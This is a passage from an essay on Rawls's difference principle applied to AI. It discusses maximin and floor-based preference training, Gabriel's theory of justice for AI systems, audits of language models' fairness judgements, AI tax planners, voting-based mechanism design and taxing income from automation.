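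Rawls used primary goods to avoid comparing people's satisfaction, but reward scores do compare it. Wealthy lawyers who dislike a chatbot's style would count as worse off than poor people who find it adequate. Rawls also applied the difference principle only after securing equal liberties. Maximin training has no such earlier step, so if raters who enjoy insults aimed at a minority were the worst-served group, the algorithm would adjust the model to please them. Zhong and colleagues leave others to decide which preferences should be admissible.

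The definition of the groups also matters. A single reward model pools the preferences within each group, so a minority inside a group can still lose out. Splitting the group would protect that minority, but it may lower the best minimum that a model can achieve and cannot raise it. Rawls faced a similar question about how broadly to define the worst-off group, though he at least had a reason for his choice, based on social position.

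Maximising the lowest expected score also does not always produce a compromise. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, half the population values answers A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. All three answers have the same average value, and maximin selects B. But a model that gave answer A half the time and C the other half would also give each group ½ on average. Zhong and colleagues avoid this in their main analysis by considering only models that always give the same answer to a given question.

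### Floors for individuals

A developer who wants to avoid sorting people into groups can apply maximin to individual raters, but then a single pair of raters can decide the outcome. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) sets each person's welfare at zero when the model chooses between answers at random. If two raters have exactly opposite preferences, any gain for one is an equal loss for the other, so the lowest welfare in the population can never exceed zero. A model that answers at random gives everyone zero, so plain maximin would accept it even if thousands of other people agreed on something better. This is a more extreme form of the objection that the difference principle lets a tiny loss at the bottom outweigh any gain above it.

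Wojtowicz and colleagues instead maximise total welfare on condition that nobody falls below a floor:

maximise *w*₁*U*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ, provided that each *U*ᵢ is at least *b*ᵢ

Here *U*ᵢ is a person's welfare, *w*ᵢ is its weight in the total and *b*ᵢ is that person's floor. This is the guaranteed-minimum rule, the kind of mixed rule that Weidinger and colleagues wanted to test. It also works for groups. A floor of zero is always possible, because random answers satisfy it. If the developer sets the floor at the highest level that everyone can reach at once, the rule becomes a form of maximin that uses total welfare to break ties. For the two opposed raters, it would leave both at zero and maximize the total welfare of everyone else.

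They also showed that the solution with floors maximises a weighted total in which anyone who would otherwise fall below the floor gets extra weight and everyone else keeps their original weight. Unlike prioritarianism, this rule gives extra weight only where a floor requires it.

The team calculated the effects for 2,387 people who had compared answers from language models. Some of them would do worse than with random answers, both under standard RLHF and when the model maximised total welfare. Floors removed the worst losses but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more. Most of this reduction came from a small number of people whose preferences were hard to accommodate without making everybody else worse off. The team based these calculations on people's recorded choices and did not test a retrained chatbot. The calculations also assume that a fixed list of 15 features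 captures what people care about in an answer.

### Raters who exaggerate

A fixed set of comparisons does not respond to incentives the way able workers do. The majority's score for detailed answers does not fall when training favours the minority, and no group has to receive more in order to increase the total to be shared. The argument from incentives therefore gives no reason to favour any group of raters.

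Raters can still misreport what they want, and maximin gives them a reason to, because it helps whoever appears worst-off. In the example of the four models, suppose the majority's raters choose as if every model except the brief one were worth 0 to them. The lowest score after the penalty is then 1 for the brief model, 0 for the starting model and −1 for the other two. Maximin therefore selects the brief model, and the majority gets 10 instead of 7. Zhong and colleagues assume that raters are honest, and they report that Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues later showed that procedures like Zhong's can reward dishonest ones.

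Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a rule that draws one rater at random for each question and answers as that person would want. Raters have no reason to lie, because a rater's report matters only when she is drawn, and then she does best by telling the truth. Under the paper's assumptions, standard RLHF has the same average effect on each person as this rule, so if raters always choose the answer they prefer, it also gives them no reason to lie. Pooling thus has an advantage that maximin lacks. But drawing raters at random can do great harm when most people mildly prefer what a few strongly oppose, and in the worst case it achieves almost none of the possible welfare.

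A rater who exaggerates resembles the high earner in Cohen's bluffing case. The government can discover the earner's bluff by raising the tax and seeing whether she works less. A developer has no comparable test for the rater, because the rater's choices are the only evidence of what she wants.

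## When AI systems allocate goods or set the rules

Maximin training for a chatbot determines whose preferences about answers count. More is at stake when a government, hospital or bank uses an AI system to decide who gets benefits, treatment or credit, because these are much closer to Rawls's primary goods. In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, Iason Gabriel (2022) argues that Rawls's principles apply directly to such systems.

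### From institutions to a single system

Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, reasons as follows:

1. Principles of distributive justice apply to a practice if society needs it to stop many separate transactions from adding up to unfair inequality, or if it profoundly affects people's chances in life.
2. Courts, welfare offices and lenders meet these conditions. They consist of people and technology working together, and AI systems now shape whom they release on bail, support or lend to.
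3. The principles therefore apply to the AI systems that these institutions use.

Under the difference principle, an AI system that allocates goods or sets rules must leave the worst-off at least as well off as any alternative design would, even if it already improves on current practice. Gabriel thinks taxing the winners afterwards is not enough, because some harms are hard to repair with money. A benefits system that treats every claimant as a suspected fraudster damages claimants' self-respect even if it pays them in full.

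The argument shows that being technology does not exempt AI systems from principles of justice. It is less clear that each system must satisfy the difference principle on its own. Suppose a country can license one of two lending systems. The first lends more to poor applicants and adds 3 units to the income of the worst-off, who also get 9 units from taxes. The second adds only 2 units, but it makes lending more profitable, and taxes on those profits raise what the worst-off get from taxes to 12 units. A regulator who looked only at lending would choose the first system and leave the worst-off with 12 units instead of 14. Rawls applied his principle to the whole basic structure to avoid this kind of mistake.

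Gabriel also asks whether a system does the most it can for its own "least advantaged member", who may not be among the worst-off in society. The poorest mortgage applicants are usually richer than people who could never apply for one. A lender could offer those applicants better terms by raising fees on basic bank accounts, which would harm people who have less.

A single company has a further excuse, because if one bank accepts lower profits to lend to poorer people, its rivals may take its other customers and drive it out of business. A company that supplies the credit score every bank uses has less of an excuse. Applicants it marks down cannot go elsewhere, so its scoring rule works much like a law.

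Gabriel's appeal to profound effects raises Cohen's dilemma again, since an engineer's choice of employer can have profound effects too. Gabriel thinks search engines and recommendation systems probably have such effects, but he is unsure whether they help to keep shares fair over time. For systems outside the basic structure, he claims only that they must be compatible with just institutions and that developers have a duty not to undermine those institutions. This weaker claim is easier to defend. It would forbid a company from selling landlords a tool for turning away tenants by race, but it would not require the company to design every product for the worst-off.

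### How language models judge their own share

If institutions hand such decisions to language models, it matters which standard of fairness the models apply. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with 150 people on the same questions. Each played one of four pirates who had found ten items of treasure. Some questions asked whether the pirate's share was acceptable, and others whether the pirate would rather swap it for someone else's.

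In one question, the whole treasure is worth $236 to one of four pirates, who receives a trophy and a jacket worth $73 to her. This share passes two of the tests that Han and colleagues used. It is proportional, because it exceeds a quarter of the total ($59). It also exceeds her maximin share ($55), which is the most she could guarantee herself by dividing the items into four piles and taking the one worth least to her. A stricter test, envy-freeness, requires that she value no other pirate's share above her own. Despite its name, the maximin share has little to do with Rawls's criterion, since it is calculated from one pirate's values alone, without comparing the pirates to find who is worst off.

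The models matched individual people's answers between 55 and 67 per cent of the time. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model tested, matched them 61 per cent of the time. Models ranked the tests much as people did but were less likely to accept a share. In one comparison, pirates saw everyone's items and judged shares that were proportional, nearly proportional or at least equal to the maximin share. People accepted 86 per cent of these shares, and GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 19 per cent.

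When a swap would benefit both pirates, every model took it more than 80 per cent of the time, while people took it less than half the time. But most models never made a swap that helped another pirate at their own expense, whereas a substantial fraction of people did.

This doesn't fit strict equality, since the models readily accepted mutual gains regardless of the effect on the gap between pirates. It doesn't show a commitment to maximin either. Someone who gave priority to the worst-off would sometimes give up value to a poorer pirate, but Han and colleagues sorted swaps by who gained, not by who was worse off, so their results cannot show how often a model passed up a chance to do this. The models also judged only their own shares, and might be more generous when dividing treasure among others.

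The wording of the question mattered too. Han and colleagues examined the written reasoning of three models, which usually tested for proportionality or envy when asked whether a share was acceptable, but usually considered only their own gain when asked about a swap. A hospital may therefore get a different idea of fairness if it asks a model to negotiate for a department than if it asks the model to review the budget.

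### Equal division or patient benefit

*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 208 cases about patients with rare diseases. In each case, the model had to choose between two defensible actions, such as paying for an expensive treatment or keeping the money for other patients. Each action represented one of four principles: helping the patient, avoiding harm, respecting the patient's wishes, or justice. When justice was an option, the models chose it 57 to 70 per cent of the time, more often than any other principle.

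Zhao and colleagues divided justice into four kinds: giving priority to greater need, removing barriers to access, equality, and the greatest overall benefit. Most of the choices for justice fell under equality, and the researchers conclude that models favour equal distribution over medical need. This is doubtful because their definition of equality concerns whether a treatment that costs, say, $2 million a year is justifiable when it takes a disproportionate share of a limited budget. A utilitarian would refuse such a treatment if the money could do more good elsewhere, and a follower of maximin would refuse it if the money could help someone sicker. An egalitarian might refuse it for a third reason. An answer of only "A" or "B" doesn't show which reason, if any, the model followed.

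Need is the kind of justice closest to maximin, but each case set justice against some other principle, so no model had to choose between equality and need. In these cases, models often put a shared budget ahead of the individual patient, but this doesn't show that they would divide the budget equally. It also doesn't show that doctors would choose differently, because Zhao and colleagues did not give the cases to a human comparison group.

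GPT models also had nearly six times the odds of choosing the patient's wishes when the case gave the decision to an individual rather than a committee, which Zhao and colleagues call an authority bias. But they compared different cases rather than changing the decision-maker within the same case. Some of the difference may be sensible, since committees usually deal with scarce budgets while patients usually decide about their own bodies.

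### A planner that learned to tax

These models judged single cases. Other researchers have trained systems to set a general rule while people or simulated workers respond to it, which is closer to the problem Mirrlees studied. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) trained both the government and the workers with reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to increase a score.

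The simulated workers gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses. Workers differed in how much they earned from a house, and the planner could see their incomes and trades but not their skill. At the start of each of ten tax years, the planner set a tax rate for each income bracket, and it shared the revenue equally. The workers learned to do as well as they could for themselves after tax.

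Zheng and colleagues trained planners for two goals, neither of which was maximin. One was average welfare with extra weight for workers with low earnings. The other was equality multiplied by productivity. The four systems compared at the start of this report show how the second goal differs from Rawls's. If equality runs from 0, when one group has everything, to 1, when all have the same, and follows the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, the results are:

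| System | Average income | Equality | Product | Income of the worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1.00 | 10.0 | 10 |
| B | 20 | 0.77 | 15.3 | 14 |
| C | 30 | 0.53 | 16.0 | 12 |
| D | 40 | 0.33 | 13.3 | 5 |

The product is highest under C, although the worst-off do better under B. A planner can therefore improve the balance between equality and output while leaving the poorest with less.

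In a simple economy where each worker chose only how much to work, the planner set almost the same taxes as Saez's formula. In the richer economy with four workers, it beat that formula by 8 per cent on weighted welfare and 12 per cent on the product. With ten workers, the gains were 2 and 8.6 per cent. Higher taxes made incomes more equal but reduced output, and high earners learned to shift income between years so that more of it was taxed at lower rates.

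When the planner raised the tax rate on a high bracket that only the most skilled worker reached, that worker bought less wood and stone. Prices fell, and the two least skilled workers earned less from selling materials. An ordinary estimate from the simulated tax records put the elasticity of earnings at about 0.87, but the Saez formula produced the most welfare with an assumed value of about 3. In the earlier formula for the largest grant, raising the elasticity from 0.87 to 3 would lower the best flat rate from 53 to 25 per cent. The simulation exaggerates the effect because it has only four workers and one rich customer, but a surgeon's hours affect a porter's wages in the same way.

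*The AI Economist* (2020), an earlier paper on the project, also reports a test on people recruited online. The learned tax balanced equality and productivity about as well as the Saez formula and did better on weighted welfare. Zheng and colleagues wrote that their results were not ready for use as real policy.

Later projects have replaced the simulated workers with language models. *LLM Economist* (2025) describes a planner that sets seven tax brackets for 100 workers, all run on a small Llama model, and compares the results with those of the Saez formula and American federal rates. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that a language-model planner produced the best social outcome of four tax systems in its simulation, including Saez's. The quality of such a planner is limited by how realistic its workers are. If they are as uniform and self-interested as the pirates in Han and colleagues' audit,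 they may work less under a tax that real people would accept, or overlook reasons for working other than pay. These simulations cannot settle the dispute about elasticities, because the simulation itself determines how strongly its workers respond to taxes.

### A rule that people voted for

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind trained a system for a different goal, winning votes. In their game, one player received 10 coins a round and three others received between 2 and 10. Each player chose how much to put into a common fund, which grew by 60 per cent and was then shared out according to a rule.

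Suppose the three poorer players each contribute both of their 2 coins, while the richest contributes 5 of her 10. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. The table shows how three familiar rules would divide it, and how contributions changed when people with unequal endowments played under each rule.

| Rule | Richest player gets | Each poorer player gets | What happened to contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
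| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 | Fell over time |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 | Rose |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 | Poorer players' rose, richest player's stayed flat |

The third rule rewards players for the fraction of their coins they give rather than the number, but the richest player gets back only half of what she puts in, so she has little reason to contribute. The system's own rule also rewards the fraction given, but it pays almost nothing to anyone who gives less than about half of their coins. It won 66 per cent of the votes against equal shares, 61 per cent against payment in proportion to coins, and 54.5 per cent against the third rule. When endowments were most unequal, it had no clear lead over the third rule.

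Koster and colleagues also trained a version on simulated players who cared only about their own returns. That version paid mainly the three poorer players, which seems a good way to win three of the four votes. When real people played, the richest player soon stopped contributing, the fund shrank, and the poorer players lost too. This result illustrates the argument for incentives, because the rule took more from the richest player than it would have at the peak of Rawls's curve, where the worst-off do best.

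Maximising votes is still a different aim from helping the worst-off. In this game the poor were always the majority, so a rule that won votes often helped them too. If three comfortable players could outvote one poor player, the training would favour the comfortable. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger and suggest building in protection for minorities. Their rule also gave almost nothing to someone who contributed nothing, which is reasonable for a player who keeps her coins but not for someone unable to work. The richest player was rich by chance and gave coins, not effort, so the game provides little evidence about how surgeons respond to tax.

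For a later game, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues trained a system to maximise players' total earnings (*Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, 2024). Four players drew money from a shared pool and chose how much to return, and the returned money grew by 40 per cent. Under equal allocations, people kept too much, and all four players were still active at the end in only 5 per cent of games. When allocations were based on what people had returned, the pool lasted in 60 per cent of games, but never with all four players still active. Anyone who returned nothing got nothing in the next round and could not recover.

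The trained system cut off players who gave too little, though usually only briefly, and allocated more generously when the pool was full. The total was about 150 per cent higher than under proportional allocation, and inequality was roughly half as great. Reducing inequality was not the system's objective, but it did so because a player with no money cannot contribute. This is a reason to help the poor only while others gain from what the poor contribute.

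### When machines do more of the work

If machines replace much of people's work, the wish of able people for higher pay should limit redistribution less. A machine does not need a higher wage to work harder. But someone has to pay for the machine, and the income it earns can be a reward for any of three things:

- **Effort.** Engineers design and maintain the machines. If they work less because of a tax, output falls, as it does with surgeons.
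- **Investment.** Owners give up money now in return for more later. If a tax takes too much of the return, they build fewer machines or build them in another country.
- **Rent.** Some owners get more than it would take to keep them supplying what they own. The owner of land next to a power station may charge a data centre a fortune for it, but the land would still be there if a tax took the whole increase.

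The earlier formula shows why the difference matters. Suppose earnings from work have an elasticity of 0.5, returns on investment have an elasticity of 1, and rents do not respond to tax. If a government can tax each separately, the rates that raise the most revenue are about 67 per cent on work, 50 per cent on investment and 100 per cent on rents. These rates collect about 38 per cent of what income from work would be without taxes, 25 per cent of what income from investment would be, and all of the rent. The elasticity for investment is an assumption, and the calculation ignores any effect of one kind of income on another.

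| Economy | Work | Investment | Rent | Largest grant per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do most of the work | 60 | 30 | 10 | 40.6 |
| Machines do most, and their owners compete | 20 | 70 | 10 | 35.2 |
| Machines do most, and a few owners collect large rents | 20 | 30 | 50 | 65.2 |

Automation can therefore shrink or enlarge the grant even if total income stays the same. In the second economy, income would have to grow by about 15 per cent before the grant was as large as in the first. In the third, the worst-off could receive far more, but only if the government could tax a few very powerful owners. For a hospital porter who has lost his job, the grant also has to replace his wages.

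Rents are hard to identify because part of what looks like rent can be the reward for taking a risk. Once a company has built a system that designs medicines, a surprise tax on all its profits would not undo the invention. But investors would not have funded the system if they had expected the tax, and after one such tax they will expect another.

A government can avoid some of this problem with a cash-flow tax, which shares a company's costs as well as its profits. Suppose the government refunds 60 per cent of what a company invests and then takes 60 per cent of its receipts. An owner who would have spent 100 and got back 110 now spends 40 and gets back 44. Her return is still 10 per cent, so a project that was worth doing before the tax is still worth doing, and the government collects 60 per cent of any rent. But the tax doesn't refund a founder's unpaid effort, and companies can still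 try to move profits abroad.

A hospital porter could put Cohen's challenge to investors as well as surgeons. The owner of a thousand machines could reply that investing means giving up things she could enjoy now, but that is a small burden for someone already very rich, and she cannot claim to be exhausted. If she would invest only for a large return, a strict reading of the difference principle gives her no more claim to that return than the surgeon has to high pay. Governments may still have to pay her, for the same reason they pay the surgeon.

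Rawls's proposal to count leisure as a primary good works badly in an economy where machines have taken the jobs, because it assumes that work is available. It would treat an unemployed porter as no worse off than someone with a wage. A society in that position would have to stop counting the leisure of people who cannot find work, and base self-respect on something other than a job.

### A system that can see ability

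Governments cannot now observe what people could earn, but an AI system with access to school records, medical data and years of messages might be able to estimate it. Zheng and colleagues foresaw that richer data could let governments set taxes person by person, and expected that this would need "robust debate".

Such a system would remove the practical objections to a tax on ability and leave only the moral ones. Officials would no longer need to ask the intrusive questions that Cohen disliked. Gabriel suggests that a right to privacy may now belong among the basic liberties, which would rule out using much of the data the system would need. But even if everyone had published that data willingly, Rawls's objection about liberty would remain.

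Estimates can also be wrong. Suppose the system concludes that a woman could earn 200 as a surgeon and charges her 80, when she could earn only 90. She would have 10 left after a year of full-time surgery. Under a 40 per cent income tax she would pay 36, because that tax depends on what she actually earns. A tax on estimated ability therefore needs an appeals process, but it is hard to prove what someone could have earned. Students who understood the system would also have a reason to do badly in exams.

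Better enforcement of an ordinary income tax is easier to defend. Closing loopholes and stopping top earners from leaving would let a government raise more for the worst-off. But people's ability to leave, hide income or stop working also limits what a bad government can take. A ruler who could prevent all three, and whose machines did most of the work, would depend much less on anyone's cooperation. An unjust government could then take everything for itself, using the same powers that a just one would use to reach the peak of Rawls's curve. In such a society, the priority of liberty must therefore forbid coercion that was previously impractical.

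### Who should choose the rule

One argument for public choice is that it guards against domination. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, want AI systems to follow agreements that the people affected would reach, so that no party imposes its view. Because real negotiation is slow, they would let a system simulate it or apply existing rules in routine cases. They think actual bargaining, such as in a legislature or a citizens' assembly, matters most in new situations that affect many parties and need a definite agreement. Deciding how to divide what machines produce is clearly such a situation.

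Simulating the agreement instead could harm the worst-off. Levine and colleagues suggest scoring an agreement by multiplying each party's gain over having no agreement. Suppose an owner can produce 100 with her machines alone and 120 with workers' help, while the workers can produce nothing without her. The product is greatest when she gets 110 and they get 10. If better machines let her produce 118 alone, she gets 119 and they get 1. People who become less useful lose bargaining power, so they receive less under this formula. Behind the veil of ignorance, nobody knows whether they own machines, so the claims of the worst-off do not shrink in this way.

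The public might not choose Rawls's difference principle. In most of the group experiments, people chose a guaranteed minimum instead. A developer who built the difference principle into a widely used system would override that choice, even with good reasons. Gabriel accepts that a private goal cannot justify using AI in major public institutions. He wants developers to test systems in advance and explain in plain language how they perform, so that citizens can debate them.

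The public must also be able to change the rule. Estimates of how top earners respond to taxes conflict, and a system that permanently set taxes based on one of them might keep harming the people it should help. Training a planner by trial and error does not solve this problem, because such methods can settle on a poor policy without any sign that something is wrong, as Rawat (2026) warns in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*.

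When rules are easy to revise, the best-off can use each review to press for lower taxes. Rawls's division of labour between constitution and legislature is a reasonable answer, because it makes the basic liberties and the social minimum hard to change while letting legislators adjust tax rates as evidence improves. An AI system could estimate the effects of each rate without having the power to set it. Koster and colleagues similarly rejected "AI government" and left it to elected representatives to put policies into practice.

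A more conservative view is that AI developers should leave decisions about distribution to government. Legislatures can weigh taxes, schools and wages together, while a company sees only its own product. If lenders, employers and hospitals each tried to compensate for the same disadvantage, nobody would know whether their combined efforts were too little or too much. People can vote a government out or challenge its decisions in court, but someone turned down by an automated system may not even know which company to complain to.

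This is a good reason to keep tax and benefit rules in public hands, but it doesn't make the systems neutral. A credit score designed only for profit also affects who can buy a home. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a system that does exactly what its operator wants can still harm society if the operator's goals are harmful. It also argues that democratic regulation takes years or decades while technology changes quickly. If a legislature has not yet decided how a benefits system should treat uncertain claims, the developer has to choose. The developer can at least choose a setting that officials can inspect and reverse, and let people who lose their benefits appeal to a human.
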